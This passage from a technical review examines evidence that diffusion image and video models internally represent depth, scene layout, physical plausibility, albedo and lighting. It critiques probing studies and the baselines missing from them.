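Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the early steps need fine detail. During sampling, they replaced each frequency with pure noise until its signal had grown past a threshold. The finished images looked almost unchanged with a strict threshold, but looser ones made them blurry, and the word "SCHOOLBUS" lost its first letter. The blur began at a threshold where, by their formula, the replaced frequencies had at most about a twentieth as much signal power as noise. Even faint signal therefore affects the result, and a crossing at f = 3.3 understates what a trained network can use.

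### The predicted clean image is an average

The frequency argument explains why evidence about layout is available early, but not what the denoiser outputs while that evidence still fits several layouts.

Because training minimises squared error, the best output is an average. Take a scene described by one number: x_0 = +1 means that the bed is on the left and x_0 = −1 that it is on the right, with equal probability. If the noising formula turns x_0 into x_t, then by Bayes' rule the log-odds in favour of the left are 2√ā · x_t / (1 − ā), and the predicted clean value is

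E[x_0 | x_t] = tanh(√ā · x_t / (1 − ā))

Suppose the noisy value is x_t = 0.5. At ā = 0.1 the prediction is 0.17, which corresponds to a 59% probability that the bed is on the left. The prediction rises to 0.61 (80%) at ā = 0.5 and 0.9998 (more than 99.9%) at ā = 0.9.

The first of these predictions looks like a double exposure, with a bed at 59% strength on the left and another at 41% on the right. No training image looks like this. A depth estimator designed for photographs might detect two faint beds in it, or none. The task is easier for a depth probe fitted with squared error, because its best output is the average of the two depth maps. That average differs from the depth map of the average picture, and it is easy to confuse the two when comparing a probe with an ordinary depth estimator.

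Hong and colleagues built a toy version of the problem in video. They trained a small diffusion transformer on four-frame clips of 7 × 7 pixels, in which a white dot moves left, moves right or stays still. They then counted the bright dots in each predicted clip, where the correct total is 4. At step 200 of 1,000, the predicted clean video contained 5.0 dots on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0. After all 1,000 steps, the count was exactly 4.0. When the starting position also varied, the correct average was 3.8 because the dot sometimes leaves the frame, but the prediction at step 200 averaged only 0.7.

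Hong and colleagues attribute both errors to superposed outcomes. This fits the second result well, because with more possible positions, each gets a smaller share of the brightness, and few pass the 0.5 threshold for counting as a dot. But superposition can't fully explain the first result. In a true average, the brightness in a frame adds up to at most one dot, so no more than one pixel per frame could exceed 0.5 and the total could never exceed 4.

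The surplus must come from errors in the network's estimate. Early steps magnify these errors, because converting a noise estimate into a predicted clean image multiplies the error by √((1 − ā) / ā), which is 3 at ā = 0.1. A real network's predicted clean image can therefore mislead both by blending several scenes and by magnifying the network's errors.

### When a layout wins

A real layout affects thousands of numbers in the latent, and the evidence from them adds up. In the example with one number, the distribution of x_t has one peak while ā is below 0.5 and two peaks above that. If the two layouts differ in n numbers, each +1 in one layout and −1 in the other, the peak splits at ā = 1 / (n + 1). For n = 100, this is ā ≈ 0.01, or about level 675 of 1,000 in Ho and colleagues' schedule, compared with level 260 for a single number. The position of a bed changes many more numbers than the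 position of a door handle, so sampling should fix the bed's position first.

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, call this split speciation, and compare it to the moment when a cooling magnet acquires a direction of magnetisation. Above the critical noise level, the landscape −log P_t, where P_t is the probability distribution of noisy images, has one valley. Below it, the valley divides and each sample ends up in one of the branches. Their formula for the critical time is

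t_S = ½ · log Λ

where Λ is the variance of the data in the direction in which it varies most, and time runs so that the clean image has weight e^(−t). At t_S, ā · Λ = 1, which means that the signal in that direction is about as strong as the noise. This is the frequency rule again, applied to the strongest pattern in the data instead of to a wave.

More recent theory extends this idea without changing it much. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) applies it to data made of discrete symbols and describes a more general criterion, in which speciation happens when the average evidence for one class over another is as large as its typical random fluctuation. In the bed example, this gives the same threshold of 1 / (n + 1). According to *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026), coupling two kinds of data splits the transition into two, one for what they share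 and one for how they differ.

The best experimental evidence for a sudden transition concerns object classes. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise up to a chosen level to 10,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used a diffusion model to denoise them. They compared each new image with the original using the layers of an image classifier. Around half the maximum noise level, the similarity of the classifier's final outputs dropped sharply, so an image of a dog might become one of a jaguar. Similarity in the early layers, which respond to local features, changed smoothly.

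Beyond the transition, small parts of the original sometimes survived in an image of something else. In one example, a car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the headlights. This is hard to explain by frequency alone, since the details should then disappear before the overall scene does. Sclocchi and colleagues explain it with a model in which a class generates parts, the parts generate smaller parts, and so on. When this hierarchy is deep, the class changes abruptly at a critical noise level, while the smallest parts change gradually. A thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), adds that near the transition, at about 60% to 70% of the maximum noise time, correlations extend across the whole image.

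It is unknown whether depth has a transition like this. The depth probes improve steeply during the first few steps, which fits the theory, but Chen and colleagues' curve is an average over 371 pictures. If each picture's layout were fixed suddenly but at a different step, the average would still rise smoothly. Repeating Sclocchi and colleagues' experiment with a depth estimator in place of the classifier would test this directly.

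### What a rising probe score measures

For the samplers in these studies, a rising probe score does not mean that depth information is arriving in the network.

Chen and colleagues used a linear multistep sampler, which is deterministic because, unlike Ho and colleagues' sampler, it adds no fresh noise at each step. The starting noise and the caption therefore determine the finished picture and the depth map that MiDaS computes from it, so all the information needed for the depth label is present before the first step. A sufficiently powerful probe could recover the label exactly by running the remaining steps, decoding the latent and applying MiDaS. Lai and colleagues describe fast generators that learn the map from noise to finished data directly, so a network can do most of this computation in one or a few passes.

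In the bed example, a deterministic sampler takes any positive starting value to +1 and any negative one to −1, because paths on a line can't cross and zero is the dividing point by symmetry. At x_t = 0.5 and ā = 0.1, the predicted clean value is only 0.17, yet the sampler is certain to finish with the bed on the left. The 59% is the probability that this noisy value came from a scene with the bed on the left during training, not the chance that the sampler will produce one.

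In this tiny example, a linear probe could read the outcome straight from the noise. In a latent with 16,384 numbers, the boundaries between layouts are presumably so convoluted that no weighted sum of the starting noise comes close. What improves over the steps is how easily a linear probe can read the depth. A high score at step 5 means that one pass of the denoiser, applied to a still very noisy latent, completes much of the computation that leads from noise to layout and leaves the result in a simple form. That is a more modest claim than the sudden appearance of depth, but still an interesting one. (With Ho and colleagues' random sampler, later noise does contribute new information, and a rising score would mix the two effects.)

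*Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation of how the activations can be so much cleaner than the latent. A convolution that adds up neighbouring values with weights λ_i multiplies the standard deviation of independent noise by √(Σ λ_i²). With nine equal weights of 1/9, a smooth region keeps its value while the noise shrinks to a third. Self-attention reduces noise in the same way through its attention weights. If a position attends equally to 100 others, the noise in the average falls to a tenth.

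Unlike a local filter, attention can average over all the visible parts of a wall, even when a chair interrupts them. This might be one reason Chen and colleagues found depth easier to read from attention layers. However, the calculation assumes that the noise at different positions is independent, which is true of the input but not necessarily of deeper layers. It also explains only how the network suppresses noise, not how it estimates depth, since a clean patch of grey could be near or far.

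### The missing baseline

Chen and colleagues compared their probes with MiDaS run on the decoded noisy latent. Running MiDaS on the predicted clean image would be a stricter test, because that image is blurry but much more legible. This would require almost no extra computation, since the denoiser's output at each step already determines the predicted image. Nobody appears to have run this test for Stable Diffusion.

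At step 5 of 50, Hong and colleagues decoded Wan 2.1's predicted clean video and passed it to Video Depth Anything, a depth estimator, and to DiffusionRenderer, the network that had produced their labels. The scores below are peak signal-to-noise ratios, where higher is better.

| Property | Estimator run on the predicted clean video | Its score | Linear probe on activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
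| Depth | Video Depth Anything | 11.64 | 15.52 |
| Depth | DiffusionRenderer | 5.17 | 15.52 |
| Normals | DiffusionRenderer | 18.45 | 19.54 |
| Base colour | DiffusionRenderer | 14.81 | 15.51 |
| Roughness | DiffusionRenderer | 14.72 | 15.75 |
| Metallicity | DiffusionRenderer | 17.22 | 11.22 |

The probe beats Video Depth Anything by 3.9 points, which corresponds to about 2.4 times less squared error. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the activations contain more depth information than the predicted clean video, because the probe was trained at that same step on labels from DiffusionRenderer. It could learn the labels' scale and typical layout, and which predictions keep the error low when depth is uncertain. The estimators were not adapted to blurred input.

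If the depth maps run from 0 to 1, as the reported errors imply, a uniform grey map would score at least 6.02 on depth, which is better than DiffusionRenderer's 5.17. DiffusionRenderer has therefore probably got the scale or offset badly wrong, and its low score is little evidence of what the video contains. The probe's lead is smaller for normals, at 1.1 points, where scale is not an issue. DiffusionRenderer beats the probe on metallicity, but it has an unfair advantage there because it is compared with its own labels and shares their biases.

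The probe should also do better early on because it learns from videos that the sampler actually produced, whereas the predicted clean video is an average over everything compatible with the noise. In the bed example, a probe trained on enough outcomes would predict +1 while the denoiser's output was still 0.17. Hong and colleagues' results for ordinary colour video are consistent with this. At step 2, a linear probe scores 14.74 against 12.07 for the predicted clean video, which does not overtake the probe until about step 8. Colour has no special connection with geometry, so an early lead over the predicted clean image is not by itself evidence of a world model. The same objection applies to Yamamoto and colleagues' comparison, in which a vision-language model did worse on the predicted clean image than their reader did on the activations.

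A fair test would train a depth network on the clean images predicted at each step, using the same labels and training pictures as the probe. If the depth network matched the probe, the depth decoded early could be what is already visible in the denoiser's blurry predicted image. The linear form of the representation would still need explaining, but its early appearance would no longer count against the surface-statistics view. If the probe were clearly more accurate, the activations would make available depth information that is hard to recover from the predicted image, and it would be more plausible that the denoiser works out the geometry before the appearance of surfaces. If the depth network were clearly more accurate, it would mean that the probe was too weak, or attached to the wrong layer, to recover information already present in the denoiser's output.

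## Probes tested on real photographs and videos

Generated pictures have no true depth, so probes fitted during sampling have to be trained on another network's depth estimates. When a real room is photographed, a depth camera can measure it, and people can mark which shadow in the photograph belongs to which object. Several studies therefore turn existing photographs or videos into noisy latents and probe the denoiser as it processes them. This gives much better labels, but the activations may differ from those that arise when the model generates a picture.

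### Two ways to make the latent noisy

The simpler way is to encode the photograph with the VAE, mix the latent with random noise at a chosen level, run the denoiser once and save its activations. The denoiser's training inputs are prepared in the same way. With an ideal denoiser and no guidance, these latents would have the same distribution as the sampler's latents at that noise level. In practice, samplers make errors, guidance pushes latents away from that distribution, and some of these studies use an empty caption.

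The other way is inversion, which runs a deterministic sampler backwards from the photograph to recover the latents that would have produced it.

The two methods differ most in how the latent relates to the label. In the earlier one-number example, +1 means that the bed is on the left. Adding noise to +1 at ā = 0.1 gives a negative value 37% of the time, and the sampler would put the bed on the right if it started from that value. The label would still be "left", so even the best possible probe would be right only 63% of the time, whereas the outcome is certain with latents from the sampler itself.

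| Source of the noisy latent | Label | Where a deterministic sampler would go from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | Another network's estimate | The labelled picture |
| Noise added to a photograph | Measured, or marked by people | A different picture, if there is enough noise |
| Inversion of a photograph | Measured, or marked by people | Approximately the labelled picture |

### Seven questions about pairs of regions

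In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) added noise to photographs and asked yes-or-no questions about pairs of regions, such as whether they lie on the same plane or whether one is farther away than the other.

For each photograph, they averaged Stable Diffusion's activations over eight random draws of noise, then averaged the result over each region to get two vectors, v_A and v_B. A linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, gave the answer:

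answer = sign(w · v + b)

Here v is v_A − v_B for depth and support, where the order of the regions matters, and |v_A − v_B| for the other questions. Each question had 400 photographs for fitting and 100 for choosing the best layer, noise level and classifier setting. The search covered eight U-Net layers and every twentieth noise level from 1 to 1,000. The test sets had 160 to 1,000 photographs.

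The researchers ran the same test on other large vision networks. DINOv2 learns from unlabelled images, largely by producing matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. OpenCLIP learns to match images with captions. VQGAN generates images by predicting a sequence of codes. The table gives each network's area under the ROC curve (AUC) on the test photographs. AUC is the percent chance that a random "yes" pair scores higher than a random "no" pair, so guessing gives 50.

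| Question | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | VQGAN | Best noise level for Stable Diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same plane | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 81.3 | 360 |
| Perpendicular planes | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 62.0 | 160 |
| Same material | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 20 |
| One supports the other | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 84.1 | 120 |
| Object and its shadow | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 89.0 | 160 |
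| Parts of one partly hidden object | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.4 | 180 |
| Which is farther away | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.8 | 60 |

The best layer for every question was the second block of the U-Net's decoder. That block also contained Chen and colleagues' best layer for depth, so geometry was easiest to read in the same place in two quite different tests.

Loos and Linhardt found a strong position signal in this same block, so a probe could often answer the depth question by comparing the two regions' rows in the image. Zhan and colleagues also kept only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, because people find smaller differences hard to judge. Their only baseline is random guessing, and without results from a probe that receives only the regions' positions, a score of 99.6 is weak evidence of a depth map.

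A probe could use a different shortcut on the same-plane question. The researchers obtained regions by splitting up each plane, so a "yes" pair might be two pieces of the same carpet, which look alike. Perpendicular planes are harder to identify by appearance. CLIP networks are good at recognising what things are, and OpenCLIP's score of 71.8 on the perpendicular-plane question suggests that recognising floors and walls isn't enough to answer it. Stable Diffusion has its largest lead over both OpenCLIP and DINOv2 on this question, and I would give it the most weight.

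The perpendicular score may understate the geometry in the activations. Suppose the activations contained only perfect surface normals. The absolute difference between a floor (0, 0, 1) and a side wall (1, 0, 0) would be (1, 0, 1), and between two facing walls, (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), it would be (2, 0, 0). Averaged over the three axes of a box-shaped room, the differences are (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) for both perpendicular and facing pairs. Any set of weights would therefore give both kinds of pair the same average score, so none could score every perpendicular pair above every facing pair.

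### The shadow question

The shadow test is the most closely related to lighting. Given an object and a shadow from the same photograph, the classifier predicts whether the shadow belongs to that object or to another one in the photograph. Stable Diffusion scores 95.4, level with DINOv2 and OpenCLIP.

Shadows usually touch the objects that cast them, so a probe could often find the right shadow by choosing the nearest one. It could identify nearby regions by the small difference between their position signals. The results for DINOv1, an older and smaller relative of DINOv2, are consistent with this shortcut. DINOv1 scores 92.2, and its best layer for shadows is the second of 12, which probably encodes mostly local appearance and position. Its best layers for same plane and perpendicular planes are the eighth and ninth.

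The test therefore shows that a linear classifier can match objects with their shadows, which doesn't require estimating where the light comes from. Zhan and colleagues also give examples of a version of Stable Diffusion filling in a masked part of a photograph with a shadow that falls in the right direction, but only as illustrations.

### Why the best noise levels were low

The probes worked best at noise level 360 or below for all seven questions, and at level 60 for depth. In Stable Diffusion's schedule, the weights at level 60 are about 0.97 on the image and 0.24 on the noise. Chen and colleagues could read depth at step 5 of 15, which is around level 700 if the steps are evenly spaced. At that level, the weights are about 0.27 on the image and 0.96 on the noise.

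These findings are compatible, because a probe can start to work at one level and do best at another. In Chen and colleagues' study, depth error was also lower at the last step than at step 5. A search that keeps only the best level can't show how early a property becomes readable.

The two kinds of noisy latent also contain different amounts of information about their labels. Adding noise to a photograph permanently destroys some of this information, while deterministic sampling destroys none. Zhan and colleagues attribute the probes' poor results at high noise levels to this loss.

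Added noise obscures small regions most. The researchers discarded regions of fewer than 100 pixels, but a region just above that limit covers only one or two positions in the latent. A bed or a wall covers hundreds, so it stays recognisable at much higher noise levels. Chen and colleagues' score for a whole depth map depends mostly on such large areas.

Probes for the same-plane question did best at noise level 360, where image and noise have about equal weight. If noise only destroyed evidence, the lowest level would always be best. Some noise may help because the denoiser has little to do in a nearly clean latent except correct fine detail, but in a noisier one it has to work out which areas belong together.

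### Networks that generate nothing

DINOv2 can't generate a picture, but its scores are within four points of Stable Diffusion's on every question. VQGAN does generate pictures, and it has the lowest score on all seven. Learning to generate images is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for these properties to be linearly readable. (The comparison is loose, since the networks differ in size and training data.)

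At low noise, the denoiser receives an almost intact photograph, much as DINOv2 does. A good probe score then means that the denoiser is also a good vision network. This suggests that it stores more than colours and textures, but doesn't show whether it uses scene geometry to produce pictures. A depth estimate might help the denoiser distinguish faint edges from noise, or it might be a by-product of features that serve another purpose, as it presumably is in DINOv2. Tests on nearly clean photographs also provide little evidence about the early steps of sampling, when the input contains no clear picture.

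### Full depth maps and changes of viewpoint

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) criticised yes-or-no questions because a network can often answer them by recognising the objects. They instead trained probes to predict depth or surface normals at every pixel. Their photographs came from NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes recorded with a depth camera, and NAVI, a set of objects with accurate 3D models.

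They also tested, without a probe, whether activations stay the same when the camera moves. They matched each point in one view to the point with the most similar activations in another view, kept the 1,000 most distinctive matches, and counted how many were correct.

The table compares Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the base-size versions of DINOv2 and CLIP. For the matching test, it uses each network's best layer.

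| Test | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth error, rooms (metres) | 0.480 | 0.331 | 0.945 |
| Normal error, rooms | 24.7° | 22.4° | 35.3° |
| Normal error, objects | 27.9° | 25.3° | 39.6° |
| Correct matches, objects, views up to 30° apart | 91.2% | 90.6% | 42.3% |
| Correct matches, objects, views 90° to 120° apart | 11.1% | 32.0% | 10.7% |

Stable Diffusion ranks second to DINOv2 on depth and surface normals, with CLIP far behind. CLIP's depth maps were blurry and seemed to reflect little more than rules such as "the floor is close". OpenCLIP, a larger network of the same kind, had scored 99.2 on identifying which region is farther away, so that task evidently requires very little knowledge of geometry.

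El Banani and colleagues use a nonlinear probe that combines activations from several layers, because they see no reason why a network should encode depth linearly and think it may spread the information across layers. This design makes the probe more sensitive, but the probe could also do some of the visual processing itself, and they didn't test it on a randomly initialised network.

The comparison between networks partly makes up for this. The same probe did badly on CLIP, so it can't produce a good depth map from just any activations. But CLIP may discard the fine detail a probe needs. MAE is a better check because it learns to fill in missing patches of pictures, so it has to represent visual detail. The probe's depth error was 0.660 metres on MAE and 0.480 metres on Stable Diffusion, which suggests that detail alone doesn't explain Stable Diffusion's lower error.

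DINOv2's lead also calls for some caution, because its developers used NYUv2, among other datasets, to select its training images. Stable Diffusion received photographs with almost no added noise and an empty caption, and low noise levels again seemed to work best.

The matching results look much worse for Stable Diffusion. In pairs of indoor views, its share of correct matches fell from 66.4% when the views were less than 15° apart to 8.4% when they were more than 60° apart. With chairs, it confused one leg with another and one corner of the seat with another. El Banani and colleagues suggest that the activations combine the type of part with its place in the picture, such as "chair leg, on the right". They suspect a link with a known fault in 3D models built with diffusion models, where an animal can end up with several faces.

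Poor matching between views doesn't contradict the depth results. A depth map describes a scene from one camera position, which is all a single picture requires. Ding's probes could also recover the camera's direction from Stable Diffusion's activations. Activations that encode this direction will differ between views of the same point, and a matching test counts that difference as a failure.

*How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) supports this doubt about the test. It probes video models for 3D points, depth and camera position, and compares the results with a test of how well the models match points across views. DINOv2 and V-JEPA, a video network that doesn't generate video, did well on the matching test but significantly worse than video generators in the 3D probes. Among video diffusion models alone, though, those that matched points better also tended to do better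 in the 3D probes.

*Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) uses a stricter version of the surface-normal probe. The probe receives several views at once and has to express all the normals in a shared coordinate system, so a wall must have the same normal in every view. Because the probe has an attention layer for combining views, it might do some of the alignment itself.

### Running a video back into noise

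Inversion avoids the mismatch between label and latent. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, applied it to three video models: the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-Video. In the notation used earlier for flow matching, where t = 1 is pure noise, one backward step of size h is

z_(t+h) = z_t + h · v(z_t, t)

Undoing a sampling step exactly requires the velocity at z_(t+h), which is not yet known, so the researchers use the velocity at z_t instead. They show that for a smooth velocity the accumulated error is at most proportional to h, so halving the step size halves the bound. Their main experiments use 100 steps.

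The property they probed was physical plausibility. In IntPhys, one of their two main benchmarks, an object may pass behind a screen and vanish, change shape, or reappear in the wrong place. InfLevel, the other, includes violations of gravity and solidity. This goes beyond depth, because a hidden object has a place in the scene although no pixel shows it. (The clips are existing videos with known labels, but the ones in IntPhys are computer-rendered.)

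For each block, Esmati and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions and frames and fitted a linear probe to classify single clips. Wan's average accuracy was 81.27% when its input was halfway between clean video and pure noise, compared with 71.36% for the large version of V-JEPA 2, a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. Probes on the VAE latents scored 50%, the same as guessing.

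Both averages cover all of a network's blocks, so a network that concentrates the information in a few blocks scores lower than one that spreads it out. The ten-point gap therefore doesn't show that Wan's best block beats V-JEPA 2's best.

The result for the VAE latents is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a benchmark's possible and impossible clips differ only in the order of events, averaging over frames removes the difference, and a linear probe on the averaged latents has to fail. IntPhys comes close to this because it pairs its clips under identical conditions. The paper doesn't specify whether the probes on VAE latents used averages, but if they did, chance accuracy would be no surprise. A transformer, even one with random weights, mixes information between frames before the averaging. Esmati and colleagues didn't test a transformer with random weights, so it remains uncertain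 how much of the 81% comes from training.

The best blocks were in the middle or later part of each network: block 22 of 30 in Wan, 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and 17 of 28 in LTX-Video. Probes on the best block scored above 76% at every noise level except zero. Probes did worse when there was little noise, the opposite of what one would expect from Zhan and colleagues' depth question. Inversion preserves information about the video at high noise, which may explain part of the difference.

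On IntPhys 2, which has realistic scenes and moving cameras, all the networks scored between about 55% and 68%, and the video generators had no overall advantage. LTX-Video did best among the generators, although Wan had done best on the easier benchmarks. This result weakens the researchers' tentative suggestion that narrower networks represent physics more cleanly because they have less capacity to encode texture.

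### Position, speed and damaged blocks

Esmati and colleagues also used simulated clips of a thrown ball to test whether linear probes could predict its starting position and speed from the activations. The probes explained at least 99% of the variance in position in all three models. For speed, they explained 88% in Wan and at least 99% in the other two.

These measurements are accurate, but making them requires little understanding of physics. With a fixed camera, the first frame shows the starting position, and the speed follows from how far the ball moves between frames. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, another network that learns from video without generating it, did about as well.

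To find out which blocks matter for the output, the researchers then damaged them one at a time. At every sampling step they replaced a block's output h with

h + 0.5 · σ(h) · n

where σ(h) is the standard deviation of each token's activations and n is random noise. They inverted the resulting video and used their plausibility probes to score it. In Wan, damage to blocks 0 to 8 reduced the plausibility score most, with a peak around blocks 3 to 5. CogVideoX was most sensitive in its first few blocks, and LTX-Video at both ends.

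The blocks most sensitive to noise were far from block 22, the most readable block in Wan. Esmati and colleagues infer that physical structure forms early and becomes easy to read only later. But noise in an early block passes through every later block and can damage many aspects of a video, and the probe might respond to that general damage. The experiment therefore shows that early blocks affect the output, but does not establish that the information the probe reads is the reason.

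### Does the exact path matter?

With 20 inversion steps instead of 100, Wan's recovered noise reproduced the original videos with mild loss of quality, but probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. Using 40 steps restored most of the lost accuracy. Heun's method, which estimates each step more accurately, restored part of it at 20 steps.

Esmati and colleagues conclude that the physical information is in the exact path through the latent space, and that an approximate path can produce the right video without containing that information. They therefore criticise adding noise, because it moves the latent off the video's own path.

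The last point is correct, but the failure of a rough inversion is a poor guide to what happens when one adds noise to a video. The denoiser was trained on noised videos, and for an ideal model a noised video lies on a path to some other video. A rough inversion can produce latents that lie on no normal path. It is also unclear from the paper whether the researchers fitted new probes for each number of steps. If they reused the probes from 100 steps, some of the drop could come from the change in inputs.

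Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, did add noise and used one of the same models, CogVideoX-2B. They tested it on videos from other AI generators, which people had rated for whether the events looked physically possible. At noise level 600 of 1,000, a linear probe on block 10 had an AUC of 0.638, about 0.10 higher than the same probe on the noised VAE latents. The extra noise did not lower the probe's AUC, which was 0.606 at level 200.

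The activations encoded, in large part, which generator had made the video. When Tang and colleagues fitted and tested probes on one generator's videos at a time, the AUC ranged from 0.534 to 0.712. Probes fitted on one generator and tested on another averaged only 0.538. Visual quality explained little of the result. A probe that used only an automatic quality score reached 0.555, and removing the part of the activations that varied linearly with that score hardly changed the AUC.

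The gap between the two studies may not be due to inversion, because they also differ in almost everything else. One used clear violations with certain labels, such as a ball that vanishes behind a screen, while the other used human ratings of generated videos, which are noisier and cover more varied faults. Neither study probed the same videos with and without inversion.

Tang and colleagues provide some evidence that activations from noised videos resemble those from sampling. They trained a small nonlinear network on noised videos. During generation, they started four videos for each caption and used the network's scores to choose which two to drop at level 600 and which one to drop at level 400. On a benchmark of physical plausibility, the remaining CogVideoX-2B videos scored 0.515, compared with 0.490 when the choice was random. The gain is small, but it means that at least some of what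 the network learned from noised videos still applied during generation.

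## Evidence on lighting and surface colour

Researchers have tested for depth directly by fitting linear probes and comparing the results with depth maps. Nobody appears to have done the same for light direction or irradiance (the amount of light reaching each point on a surface) in a latent diffusion model. Chen and colleagues left lighting to later work. Ding's 2026 overview of earlier findings from frozen models mentioned depth, main objects and 3D properties, but not light direction.

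The most direct evidence comes from Zhan and colleagues, who tested for which shadow belongs to which object, and from Hong and colleagues, who probed for base colour and materials. Less direct evidence comes from small adapters that make a generator output albedo or shading, from activations copied between pictures with different lighting, and from spheres that generators add to photographs.

### Why lighting is harder to probe than depth

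Lighting is a property of the whole scene. One lamp affects every surface it reaches, and it may be outside the frame. A depth probe can predict a separate value at each position, but a probe for light direction has to predict a single direction from activations across the image.

The choice of what to probe for also matters more. On a matte surface, ignoring cast shadows, shading is proportional to

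max(0, n · l)

where n is the surface normal and l is the direction towards the light. Suppose a room has a floor and a side wall, and the light comes either from directly above or directly from the side. The first light makes the floor bright and the wall dark, and the second does the opposite. Now suppose that the activations at each position contain perfect linear codes for both n and l. A linear probe can only add a score for the surface to a score for the light. The two bright cases include each surface once and each light once, and so do the two dark cases. The bright pair and the dark pair therefore always get the same total score, and no choice of weights can make both bright cases score higher than both dark ones.

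A linear probe for shading could thus fail even when a network's activations contain all the information needed to compute shading. Conversely, if the activations at a position encode only its shading, a probe can't recover the light's direction there, because many directions produce the same brightness.

Light is also hard to separate from surface colour. Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Shedding Light* when they asked image generators to add grey spheres to photographs. The paleness they specified in the prompt had no significant effect on the sphere's brightness, so they measured the direction and colour of the light but not its intensity.

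Labels for lighting and surface colour are scarce, partly because no camera measures albedo (surface colour) and shading separately, as a depth camera measures distance. Lighting labels also have no standard form. They can be irradiance maps, verbal descriptions or environment maps, which are 360° pictures of the incoming light. In *UniLight*, Zhang, Georgiev and colleagues (2025) describe these forms as largely incompatible and train encoders to translate them into a shared code. When they left out an extra training target for light direction, the share of searches that ranked the correct match first fell from 24.9% to 10.2%. This suggests that a network can learn to match scenes by their lighting and still represent light direction poorly, but the encoders learned from lighting data, so the result isn't evidence about image generators.

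The Multi-Illumination dataset, which Giroux and colleagues used, is suitable for a direct probe. It contains 1,015 indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 flash directions with a grey sphere and a chrome one in view. The furniture and colours stay the same while the light changes, so a probe couldn't infer the light from the type of room. However, a flash aimed to the left brightens the left of the picture, and the probe could use that as a shortcut. A second probe given only a blurred brightness map would show how much of the first probe's score came from this shortcut.

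### Adapters that output albedo and shading

The main evidence on albedo and shading comes from *Generative Models: What Do They Know?* (2023). Du, Kolkin and colleagues made small changes to several image generators so that each would output a map of a scene property instead of a picture.

Their method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a network's weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to some of its layers. If a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes

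o = W · a + W_u · W_l · a

W_l reduces the input to a few weighted sums, and W_u converts these into a change in the output. The number of sums is the adapter's rank. A 1,280 × 1,280 matrix has 1,638,400 weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 20,480. One of the two new matrices starts at zero, so training begins from the original network's behaviour.

Du and colleagues add adapters to Stable Diffusion's self-attention and cross-attention layers and train a separate set for each property. The encoded image passes through the U-Net once, with a caption such as "albedo" or "shading", and the VAE's usual decoder turns the output into a map. The training labels come from other networks: Omnidata-v2 for surface normals, ZoeDepth for depth, and a self-supervised method called Paradigms for albedo and shading.

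The adapters need little data and few weights, but the strongest evidence for this comes from two separate experiments on surface normals. An adapter with 0.04% as many weights as the model gave good results after training on 4,000 images, and a larger one, with 0.17% as many, produced a recognisable map after training on only 250. Du and colleagues don't report similar tests for albedo or shading, but they note that adapters for these two properties usually needed about half as many training steps as those for normals and depth.

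The table gives the errors on generated images, measured against the labelling networks' outputs, so lower is better. StyleGAN is a family of generators that produce a picture in one pass from a short code. The multi-step version of Stable Diffusion produces each map through ordinary sampling, with the encoded image as an extra input.

| Generator | Pictures it generates | Normals (mean error) | Depth (RMSE) | Albedo (RMSE) | Shading (RMSE) |
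| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQGAN | Faces | 19.97° | 0.182 | 0.0345 | 0.0106 |
| StyleGAN-v2 | Faces | 16.93° | 0.153 | 0.0283 | 0.0110 |
| StyleGAN-XL | Faces | 15.28° | 0.134 | 0.0287 | 0.0125 |
| StyleGAN-v2 | Bedrooms | 13.94° | 0.090 | 0.0270 | 0.0074 |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet classes | 24.09° | 0.218 | 0.1065 | 0.0119 |
| Stable Diffusion, single step | Varied | 16.63° | 0.118 | 0.0487 | 0.0118 |
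| Stable Diffusion, multi-step | Varied | 21.41° | 0.204 | 0.0881 | 0.0099 |

The shading scores are hard to interpret. Du and colleagues judge that albedo and shading recovery fails for StyleGAN-XL on ImageNet, which also generates poor images. Yet its shading error, 0.0119, is almost the same as that of single-step Stable Diffusion, which they count as a success. Shading maps may vary so little that even a bad one gets a low error. The study doesn't report the error from always guessing the average map, which would settle this. The albedo errors are further apart, at 0.1065 for StyleGAN-XL and 0.0487 for Stable Diffusion.

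Du and colleagues also argue that better generators contain better maps. Among the three face generators, image quality improves from VQGAN to StyleGAN-XL, with a standard distance between generated and real pictures falling from 9.6 to 3.62 and then 2.19. Errors in normals and depth fall in the same order, but the albedo error falls once and then levels off, and the shading error rises. Normals also improve steadily across Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, which is a cleaner comparison because these versions share the same architecture. These results give the claim some support for geometry but none for shading.

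On real photographs, Du and colleagues could check only normals and depth against measurements. The only evidence that Stable Diffusion's adapters recover albedo and shading is therefore that their results agree with one estimator's on generated images.

### Does an adapter reveal knowledge or teach it?

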